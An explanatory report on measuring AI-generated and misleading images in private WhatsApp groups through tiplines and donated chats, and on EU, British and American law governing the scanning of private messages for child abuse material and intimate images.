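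The breakdown of misinformation by type is a useful baseline because the data predate good image generators. Old photographs with false captions made up 34% of the misinformation, memes with invented quotes or statistics 30%, and doctored photographs about 10%. Most of this was already easy to make, so a free image model removes few obstacles. The model matters more for a picture like the mayor's arrest, where no old photograph would work.

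### Donated chats

Public groups don't represent family chats well, so Garimella and the political scientist Simon Chauchard built a tool that lets people donate messages from their own groups. The tool removes names, phone numbers and email addresses, and blurs faces. Studies based on these donations mostly examine messages that WhatsApp labels "forwarded many times".

Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, used it in three countries:

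| | India | Indonesia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 31 | 74 | 75 |
| Groups | 164 | 97 | 140 |
| Viral messages | 604 | 177 | 610 |
| Approximate share that was misinformation | 25% | 30% | 10% |

Members of the groups almost never corrected false messages, and some of these messages kept circulating after fact-checkers had debunked them. The samples are small and unrepresentative. The Indian donors were all Hindu men from one village, although many Muslims live there, and the Indonesian donors were students.

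Liu, Rahimian and Garimella (2025), in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, used WhatsApp group messages donated by 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India. The team picked 10 districts at random and 10 villages in each, then recruited people to match each village's mix of ages, castes and religions. The donations included over 5 million messages from 5,953 groups between October 2023 and June 2024. A fact-checker labelled 2,019 viral items and found that 401, about a fifth, were misinformation.

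Liu and colleagues wanted to know how far harmful messages travel, but the donated group chats showed only when a message appeared in a group, not where it came from. If a picture reaches 100 groups and the sample includes a tenth of them, researchers see about ten groups, and only about one in 100 forwards between groups has both the sending and receiving group in the sample. Liu and colleagues therefore inferred the likely routes from the timings and fitted a simple branching tree to them. They estimated that harmful messages spread through more steps, and to more groups at each step, than other messages did. This supports WhatsApp's limits on forwarding, although the size of the difference depends on the assumed tree.

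Only about 1.5% of the messages had been forwarded often enough to count as viral. A fake nude that stays in one class group would be among the other 98.5%, which the fact-checker didn't label.

### How many pictures are AI-generated

The most direct count for WhatsApp comes from an earlier round of donations, which Garimella examined in *Generative AI and Political Discourse*. Of just over 2,000 viral items from about 400 people in three villages, dating from August to October 2023, fewer than a dozen (under 0.6%) were AI-generated. They included pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya, a scene of Israeli soldiers in Gaza, and videos of muscular Hindu monks making hateful remarks about Muslims. During the 2024 election, Garimella told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that "maybe 1%" of the content his team had seen was AI-generated (*‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election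 lies in India*, BusinessWorld).

Other sources give much higher figures. On X, an open platform where researchers can collect posts directly, *Synthetic Politics* (2025) classed about 12% of the images in posts about the 2024 American election as AI-generated. The Indian fact-checker BOOM found that 20.5% of the items it debunked in 2025 were AI-generated, up from 8.35% (Chowdhury, 2026, *BOOM Annual Report 2025*).

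| Source | What it counted | AI-generated share |
|---|---|---|
| Garimella | Viral WhatsApp items from rural India, 2023 | Under 0.6% |
| *Synthetic Politics* | Images in X posts about the 2024 American election | About 12% |
| Chowdhury | Items that BOOM debunked in 2025 | 20.5% |

All three figures could be right, because they have different denominators and come from different places and dates. BOOM's figure is a share of the falsehoods that fact-checkers chose to investigate. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) points out that fact-checkers don't check a random sample of claims, and may not know at first whether AI was involved in a claim.

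Tiplines have a similar problem because senders choose what to forward. Suppose a share $p$ of the pictures in circulation is generated, and people are $k$ times as likely to forward a generated picture to a tipline as any other. The generated share at the tipline is then

$$q=\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}$$

If 1% of pictures in the chats are generated, and people are $k = 5$ times as likely to send a generated picture to the tipline as any other picture, about 5% of the pictures the tipline receives are generated. If news stories about deepfakes make people more suspicious and $k$ rises to 20, that share rises to about 17%, even though the share in the chats is still 1%.

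By the same reasoning, a change in selection alone could explain BOOM's increase only if an AI-generated falsehood had become nearly three times as likely to be picked, relative to other falsehoods. That seems like a lot for one year, so there was probably a real increase too, especially as image and video generators improved.

Garimella's low figure has the opposite weakness, because it counts only the items that people recognised as generated. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort difficult portraits into real photographs and Midjourney pictures. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the people labelling the WhatsApp items had guessed that badly, they would have called hundreds of ordinary items AI-generated. They found fewer than a dozen, so they probably marked only clear cases and missed others. Even if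 they missed nine out of ten generated items, such items would have made up only about 5% of the sample.

That is fairly good evidence that generated pictures were a small part of viral content in those villages in 2023, but weak evidence about 2026, when generators are far better and more people use them. Liu and colleagues analysed donations running to June 2024 but didn't count AI-generated items.

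India also has a tipline specifically for AI-generated media. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and media organisations, launched its Deepfakes Analysis Unit in March 2024 in collaboration with Meta, ThePrint reported. People forward suspicious recordings or videos to the unit on WhatsApp. If staff suspect AI, they run several detection tools, and if at least three indicate manipulation, they consult outside forensic experts. The unit then publishes a report and sends it to the person who asked. This is a sensible way to use unreliable detectors, because no single tool can decide the result.

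In *Year of elections*, Raina (2024), the unit's head, wrote that it had reviewed "hundreds" of different files since the launch. That count excludes images, so it can't be used to measure the misuse of image models. She also reported that during the election the unit saw fewer deepfakes than videos with synthetic soundtracks.

In one of her examples, the unit reported cloned voices to ElevenLabs, a company that generates speech on its own servers, and ElevenLabs banned a series of users. No company can ban someone who runs a model on their own computer. Fact-checkers usually can't tell when a picture came from such a model, so the counts of AI-generated pictures in chats don't separate open-weight models from commercial services.

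AI-generated content is not necessarily deceptive. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of politics in Taiwan and India, found that people used generative AI in more ways than journalists and fact-checkers expected, and that deepfakes of events that never happened were less common than researchers had feared. Garimella's dozen items included inspirational videos and a meme about Gandhi, so it would be a mistake to count them all as misuse.

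### Fake nudes and victim services

Tiplines suit deceptive images because recipients can lawfully forward them and a correction helps. Both reasons are weaker for a fake nude. Forwarding it to a fact-checker exposes the woman to another stranger, and an article saying it is fake could draw more attention to it. She may be glad of proof, but she mostly wants the picture removed.

Helplines for victims are a better fit. They include Britain's Report Remove, for children, and the RATI Foundation's Meri Trustline in India, for people facing abuse online. As with tiplines, someone volunteers information from a private chat, but that person usually wants help and may already know who made the picture.

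Tipline records can reveal kinds of abuse that never go viral. Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline Crosses 3,000 Complaints in 2025* (2026) reports 3,012 new complaints to a Pakistani helpline in one year, including 2,586 cases of cyber harassment. That is about 250 complaints a month in a country of more than 200 million people, so it must be a tiny fraction of the harassment there. A victim is counted only if she knows about the abuse, has heard of the helpline and trusts it enough to call. An increase in complaints could therefore come from more abuse or from better advertising of the helpline.

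Researchers can't easily fill the gap with donated chats. The tool Garimella and colleagues used leaves out groups with fewer than six members and selects only viral messages. These rules protect privacy, but they also exclude many of the chats where people share intimate pictures. Relaxing them would mean collecting intimate pictures that victims don't want anyone to see.

### Why samples can't measure child abuse material

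The method fails almost completely for CSAM, because the law bars the public from forwarding it and researchers from collecting it. People may send it anyway, so tiplines need a plan for how staff should respond. Meedan's software now uses a Google service to place a screen over potentially explicit images, which spares fact-checkers some shock but doesn't determine what happens to the file. Software that downloads everything from thousands of public groups could also save illegal images before anyone looks at them.

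A 2020 study by the CyberPeace Foundation, an Indian non-profit, found more than 100 instances of abuse material in 29 WhatsApp groups. That averages between three and four per group, but a few groups could account for nearly all the instances.

Choosing the 29 groups at random wouldn't have helped much in estimating how common such groups are. If researchers had found no abuse material in a random sample of that size, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one group in ten contained any. To establish that the share was below one in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 random groups and find none. The study is a good reason to investigate the groups it found, but it doesn't show whether the problem is growing or how much of the material is generated.

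### Whose consent

Consent is simplest with a tipline, because the sender decides to forward the message. But the message may contain somebody else's name, face or phone number. Kazemi and colleagues used anonymous identifiers and didn't release the raw messages. They also warn that people could use a tipline to expose others' personal information, harass fact-checkers or flood the database with misleading material.

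Joining public groups is harder to defend. MIT's ethics committee approved the study by Garimella and Eckles and waived informed consent. The researchers' WhatsApp profile identified them as a research organisation collecting data, but probably few of the 250,000 group members looked at it. The best argument for the waiver is that a group that advertises its link to strangers can't expect much privacy. That argument is stronger for a party's campaign channel than for a group that a member thought was mostly neighbours. The researchers also recorded who belonged to each group, so the data could have revealed people's political and religious ties if the safeguards had failed.

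Garimella and colleagues argue that donation is the most ethical workable way to study private groups. Restricting the analysis to viral messages strengthens their case, because thousands of strangers may already have seen them. But the donor consents on behalf of everyone else in the group. In the Uttar Pradesh study, the median group had 104 members, and the tool collected messages for two months before and two months after the donation. The tool anonymised the messages, but in a group of that size the other 103 members had no say in whether their later messages were included.

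Garimella has also warned against using this kind of research to justify weakening encryption, telling DW that governments might cite misinformation on WhatsApp as a reason to break it. His argument is strong for deceptive images, because tiplines and donated chats already reveal a good deal about them without breaking encryption. It is much weaker for child abuse images, which these methods can't lawfully sample.

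Asking every member of a group for permission would resolve most of the objections to donating chats, but a single refusal in a group of 104 would exclude the chat. People who share deceptive or abusive pictures would have the most reason to refuse, so the remaining groups would probably contain the fewest such pictures.

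## What European, British and American rules allow and demand

Researchers can see the pictures in a chat only if someone in it cooperates, but a company that can read its users' messages needs no such help, so legislators have had to decide when it may search them and when it must. The European Union currently lets companies search private messages for child abuse material unless the messages are end-to-end encrypted. Britain can order searches even on encrypted services, but appears never to have done so. American law requires companies to report the abuse images they find, but not to look for them.

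### How the European permission lapsed and returned

Since December 2020 the EU's ePrivacy Directive has covered messaging apps as well as phone calls. It generally forbids anyone other than the users to intercept a message, or the data about who sent it to whom and when, without the users' consent. It also requires companies to erase that data once they no longer need it. Several companies had scanned messages for abuse images for years, a practice the directive now restricted.

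The EU responded in August 2021 with a temporary exception. It allowed scanning but did not require it, and was meant to last only until a permanent law was ready. The European Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022. Its draft would have required services to detect abuse material, including in end-to-end encrypted messages through client-side scanning. Parliament rejected that part in 2023, and the member states eventually did too (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The rest of the law is still under negotiation, so the EU extended the temporary exception to 3 April 2026.

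Parliament wanted to narrow the exception, but two rounds of talks with the Council, which represents the member states, produced no deal. On 26 March Parliament voted down the next extension, and the exception lapsed a week later.

In July the Council sent Parliament its own version, although Parliament had already rejected the proposal. The presidency of the Council, which rotates among the member states, had admitted in June that this would be "without precedent", according to the Council of the EU's *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026). On 9 July 314 members voted to reject the Council's text and 276 voted against rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The rejection failed because at that stage it needs a majority of all 720 members, not just of those who vote. Parliament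 did add an exclusion for end-to-end encrypted messages.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, adopted in late July, allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan voluntarily, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026).

### What the 2026 regulation permits

The regulation doesn't apply to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". "Will be" covers a picture that the app is about to encrypt, so a company can't use the regulation to justify checking it on the sender's phone. "Has been" covers a picture that the recipient's phone has just decrypted, and presumably also the old encrypted chats on Instagram, even though Meta dropped encryption there in May.

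The exclusion also affects metadata. The regulation lifts two of the directive's rules, one protecting messages and the data about them and the other requiring companies to erase that data. It lifts neither for encrypted communications, so a company can't rely on the regulation to search for suspicious patterns in who messages whom on WhatsApp, even without reading any messages.

This doesn't outlaw every use of WhatsApp's metadata. The directive makes exceptions for purposes such as billing and fraud detection, and member states can add others by law. Group names and profile pictures may not count as communications. User reports are probably lawful too, because the recipient chooses to hand over the messages. But replacing scanning with metadata analysis in Europe would require another legal basis.

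The permission is fairly broad for services that can read messages. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) covers known and new images of child abuse, as well as grooming, meaning attempts by adults to solicit children for sex. The regulation takes its definition of abuse material from a 2011 directive that includes realistic images of children, so photorealistic generated pictures count. It doesn't cover fake nudes of adults or deceptive political pictures, so companies can't use this exception to search private messages for them.

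A person has to confirm that a new image shows abuse before the company reports it. Individual matches with a list of known images don't require this check, though companies must ensure human oversight of the whole system. A locally generated picture isn't on any list when someone first sends it, so a reviewer will have to look at nearly every generated picture that software flags.

Companies must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology they use, first by about the end of January 2027 and then every year. The Commission has to design a standard form for these figures, which may be one of the more useful parts of the regulation because companies' earlier figures were hard to compare. The figures won't show how many abuse pictures the software misses.

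The regulation suspends parts of the ePrivacy Directive, but according to its preamble it gives companies no legal ground for processing personal data, so they need one under the EU's general data protection law. In August, Rath (2026) reported in *Streit um Chatkontrolle* that an almost forgotten lawsuit against the scanning of unencrypted messages might now succeed.

### The 58% fall in 2021

Supporters of a permanent permission often point to a drop in reports before the first exception began. Facebook stopped scanning its European users' private messages in December 2020, when the directive started to cover those messages. NCMEC said its reports concerning the EU fell by 58% over the following 18 weeks.

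The fall in reports is good evidence that legal uncertainty can stop detection. It was large and followed a change on a known date, whereas Meta's later encryption of Messenger took many months. Facebook filed more than nine in ten of all reports to NCMEC in 2020, so one company's decision could change the total greatly even while Google and others kept scanning.

But the figure counts reports, many of them about copies, so it doesn't show that 58% fewer children came to the attention of the police or that the amount of abuse changed. NCMEC's figures for April to July 2026, when the permission had lapsed again, could provide a second test if they separated the companies that kept scanning from those that stopped.

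The 58% figure is also of little use for judging encrypted apps. Meta could read Messenger's one-to-one chats in 2020 and mostly can't now, so the same permission restored less when it was renewed in 2026 than it did in 2021. Anyone who wants the lost reports back has to argue for scanning on the phone, and the figure is no evidence about whether that would be safe.

### What each side wants from the permanent law

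In June, Meister (2026) described the main dispute in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* as a choice between allowing services to scan all users and requiring them to scan suspicious ones. The Council favours the first and Parliament the second. The Council's proposal therefore looks stricter than Parliament's because it covers everyone, but milder because scanning would be voluntary for the services.

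| | Whose private messages | What companies could look for |
|---|---|---|
| At least nine member states | Any user's, if the company chooses | Known images, new images and grooming |
| Some other member states | Any user's, if the company chooses | Known images, in some cases new ones too |
| Parliament's negotiators | Particular users', with prior approval by a judge | Known images |
| Child-protection coalition quoted by Eurochild | Any user's, if the company chooses | All forms, including grooming |
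| German Bar Association | Particular suspects', on a judge's order | Known images |

A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, leaked to the press, describes the member states' positions. According to *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), a Chinese-language digest of the leaked documents, France and Hungary treated the inclusion of grooming as a red line, and France described giving up the scanning of encrypted content as a concession to Parliament. Spain's representative mentioned a Spanish organisation that had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This is a good reason to search TikTok's videos but weak support for searching private messages, since an outside organisation presumably found the videos where it had access to them.

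The Commission has changed its position since 2022, when it proposed compulsory detection. According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*, the commissioner for home affairs, Magnus Brunner, told Parliament in December 2025 that he was disappointed the Council wanted only voluntary detection, and that he preferred Parliament's version. A year later, Reuter reports, the Commission sides with the Council in wanting to make the permission for voluntary detection permanent. It argues that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from scanning throughout the EU.

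Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. The preamble to the July 2026 regulation gives her argument some support, since it acknowledges that permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of all users' communications interferes with the right to confidentiality. An interference can still be lawful if it is necessary and proportionate, but it is easier to defend if it has an end date than if it is permanent.

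The German data protection authorities go further than Parliament. Their joint conference's *Chatkontrolle* (DSK, 2026) asked the EU in February to give up scanning private messages altogether, including under detection orders.

Parliament's plan would protect far more people's privacy, but its supporters should admit that most of the reports that disappeared in 2021 would probably disappear again, because the plan requires a suspect first.

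Parliament's plan would limit targeted searches to known images, which seems a mistake for generated material. If a suspect makes his own abuse images, a company with an order against him could only compare his messages with a list that probably doesn't contain them. A classifier could search for new images, and its flags are far more reliable on a suspect's pictures than on everyone's. Allowing that search would add little risk for anyone else, apart from the people who write to him.

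### Encryption in the late-November text

In June the Council's presidency reported provisional agreement that encrypted communications were "included in the scope" of the permanent law, while press accounts described the same negotiations as leaving encrypted content out. Both can be true, because an encrypted service would have to assess the risk of abuse on its platform, take measures against it and answer to regulators like any other service, but it would not have to decrypt anything or create access to encrypted data. Nobody could therefore order it to search encrypted messages.

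A promise not to force companies to scan doesn't stop them from choosing to. This became important on 1 December, when the French outlet Contexte published a draft from Ireland, which holds the presidency until the end of the year. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association reads the draft as removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, which it thinks could permit voluntary client-side scanning.

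The association's reading of the draft makes sense, though its opposition to the whole scheme gives it a reason to be pessimistic. The present regulation keeps companies from scanning on phones only because it has an explicit exclusion. Without one, a similar exception in the permanent law could cover a check that runs just before encryption.

The change might have no effect in practice, since WhatsApp and Signal have campaigned against such scanning for years. It would matter more if regulators later pressed a service to reduce the risks it had identified. The June agreement leaves the choice of measures to companies "in principle", but a company that had refused a lawful form of scanning might find it harder to show that it had done enough.

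The negotiations have been stuck for months. Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) reported that the sixth round of political talks, at the end of September, ended without agreement on private chats. According to the German cable, Ireland then considered talking to the leaders of Parliament's political groups instead of the negotiators, who were refusing to change their position. Ireland denied having contacted the group leaders.

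The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the next talks, expected on 8 December. The day before, Breyer (2026) predicted in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that they would approve it. The outcome was still unknown on the afternoon of the meeting, when Reuter wrote that a deal on 8 December was far from certain. The Internet Watch Foundation wants Ireland to finalise the law "without delay" and warned that children's safety was at risk, according to O'Keeffe (2026) in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft objected to a rumoured deal that would combine voluntary scanning with broader orders, saying that it is not a compromise to give the Council mass scanning and add targeted searches on top.

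If the talks fail, the July regulation continues until April 2028, with encrypted messages excluded. This month feels urgent mostly because Ireland's presidency is ending.

### Britain's technology notices

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 gives Ofcom two different tools. The first is a set of codes that describe how services can meet their duties. The Act bars Ofcom from using these codes to recommend software that analyses private messages or their metadata, which is why its May 2026 recommendation on matching intimate images covers only publicly shared content.

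A chat in a messaging app isn't automatically private. Ofcom has to consider how many people in Britain can see the content, any restrictions on access, and how easily people can forward it. A group with thousands of members and an open invitation link could well count as public, while a class group of 30 probably wouldn't.

To reach private messages, Ofcom needs the second tool, a technology notice under section 121 of the Act. According to Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024), a notice can require a company to use a particular technology against terrorism or child abuse content, or to develop one against child abuse content. For private messages, the power covers only child abuse content, so it excludes fake nudes of adults and the mayor's photograph.

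Before sending a notice, Ofcom must get a report from an outside expert, warn the company and consider its reply. It must also consider the effects on privacy and free expression, whether something less intrusive would do, and how common the illegal content is on the service. The last of these is hard to judge for an encrypted app, because the evidence would have to come from user reports, seized phones and surveys, none of which gives a reliable rate. A company could reasonably argue that Ofcom was ordering a search to find out whether the content was common enough to justify one.

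Ofcom, or someone it appoints, must accredit any tool that Ofcom orders a company to use. The assessor checks the tool against minimum standards of accuracy, which ministers set after taking Ofcom's advice. From December 2024 to March 2025, Ofcom consulted on the standards and on its guidance, and it published its guidance and advice in May 2026. Its 2024 proposals relied mainly on auditing how a developer had built and tested a tool, with independent performance tests as a possible addition.

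An audit can show that a developer worked carefully, but it is a weak substitute for a measured error rate. An auditor can't tell from a description of the developer's procedures whether a classifier gives one false alarm in a thousand pictures or one in a million.

Tools that match known images should be much easier to accredit than tools that judge new ones. But the Act doesn't restrict notices to known images, and British law treats realistic generated images of child abuse as child abuse material, so Ofcom could in principle require services to search for new images too.

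Accuracy standards also don't measure security. A tool could match images almost perfectly and still add a dangerous flaw to every phone that ran it. Ofcom would have to consider that risk when deciding whether a particular notice was proportionate.

Britain's Online Safety Act has no exemption for end-to-end encryption, which is why Signal threatened in 2023 to leave the country rather than weaken its service. Late in the bill's passage that year, a minister told Parliament that Ofcom could issue a notice only where this was technically feasible and an accredited tool existed. Critics took this as a retreat, but the power to issue notices stayed in the Act. "Technically feasible" is also a flexible phrase, since the British trials showed that a phone can match pictures before encryption, though whether phones should do so is still disputed.

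Ofcom hasn't announced any accredited tools, so it can't yet order a company to install one, and there is no sign that it has issued a notice of any kind. In September 2026 it began an enforcement programme that covers messaging services. Ofcom uses such programmes to examine how companies are meeting their existing duties, and they may lead to investigations and fines. It could find that a company ignores user reports or leaves obviously abusive group names in place, but it would still need to issue a notice to make the company scan messages.

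### Nudity blocking on children's devices

Unlike a technology notice, which applies to a service, the British government's September 2026 plan would require nudity blocking on children's devices. Since Ofcom can't regulate devices, the government would presumably need new legislation to make the plan binding.

Of the proposals for encrypted chats, this one suits generated images best because it doesn't depend on a list of known images. Apple and Google already have software that does most of what it requires. The law would replace a warning that a child can dismiss with a block that the child can't override.

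That change makes mistakes more harmful. A 15-year-old who wants to send a doctor a photo of a rash can ignore a mistaken warning but not a block, so the rules would need an exception or a way for an adult to override it. The rules would also need to specify where the check runs. If it covers only the phone's own messaging app, as Google's warnings do, boys can still share a fake nude on WhatsApp. If it covers the camera, the photo library and every app, it becomes scanning by the operating system, where a flaw does the most damage.

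Deciding which users to treat as children is harder. A phone maker can rely on the age a parent entered during setup, which is simple and private but misses children who use an adult's old phone. Checking everybody's age would catch more of them, but adults would have to prove who they are to use their own phones without a filter. A plan limited to devices that parents have set up for children would be modest and fairly safe, though it would miss many of the teenagers who make these pictures.

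### The Take It Down Act

American law requires a company that learns of apparent child abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC, but no federal law makes it search for any. Meta could therefore encrypt Messenger without breaking its reporting duty. One constitutional reason to keep searches voluntary is that if Congress ordered them, courts might treat the companies as agents of the government and throw out evidence they had found without a warrant.

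The main federal law on intimate images is the Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, or to threaten to do so. It covers generated images if a reasonable person couldn't tell them from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

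Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, enforces this.

It isn't clear that the removal duty covers WhatsApp or Signal. The Act applies to services that are open to the public and mainly provide "a forum for user-generated content", and its list of such content includes messages. It explicitly exempts email and internet access providers, but not private messaging. A victim's lawyer would argue that Congress knew how to exempt private communications and chose to exempt only email. WhatsApp's lawyer would reply that a private conversation isn't a forum in any ordinary sense. Before the Act passed, the EFF and other digital-rights groups warned that it might put pressure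 on encrypted services.

The victim's reading is probably more natural for large groups, and the company's for a chat between two people. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems, because a valid request must include enough information for the platform to find the image. A woman who has only heard that her colleagues are sharing a fake nude of her can't give WhatsApp a link, and WhatsApp can't search for the picture.

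She would be in a stronger position if a member of the group reported the message. The report would give WhatsApp the picture and let it identify any encrypted copy still on its servers. WhatsApp could then ban the sender and delete that copy. The deletion would stop anyone who hadn't yet downloaded the picture from opening it, and might also block forwards that reuse the same stored file.

None of this would reach the copies already on her colleagues' phones. It would also miss any copy that one of them saved and uploaded again, because the new upload would have a new key and look unrelated. "Reasonable efforts" can hardly include finding copies that the company has no way to recognise. Congress gave no sign that it intended the phrase to require checks on the phone, and a court that read it that way would be drawing a large duty from two vague words.

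Encryption is less of an obstacle to the criminal part of the Act, which applies to the person who shares the picture and doesn't depend on what the company can see. A screenshot from one member of the group may be enough to start an investigation. Prosecutors would still have to show that sharing the picture privately counts as publishing, which seems likely for a group of 200 and less certain for a message to one friend.
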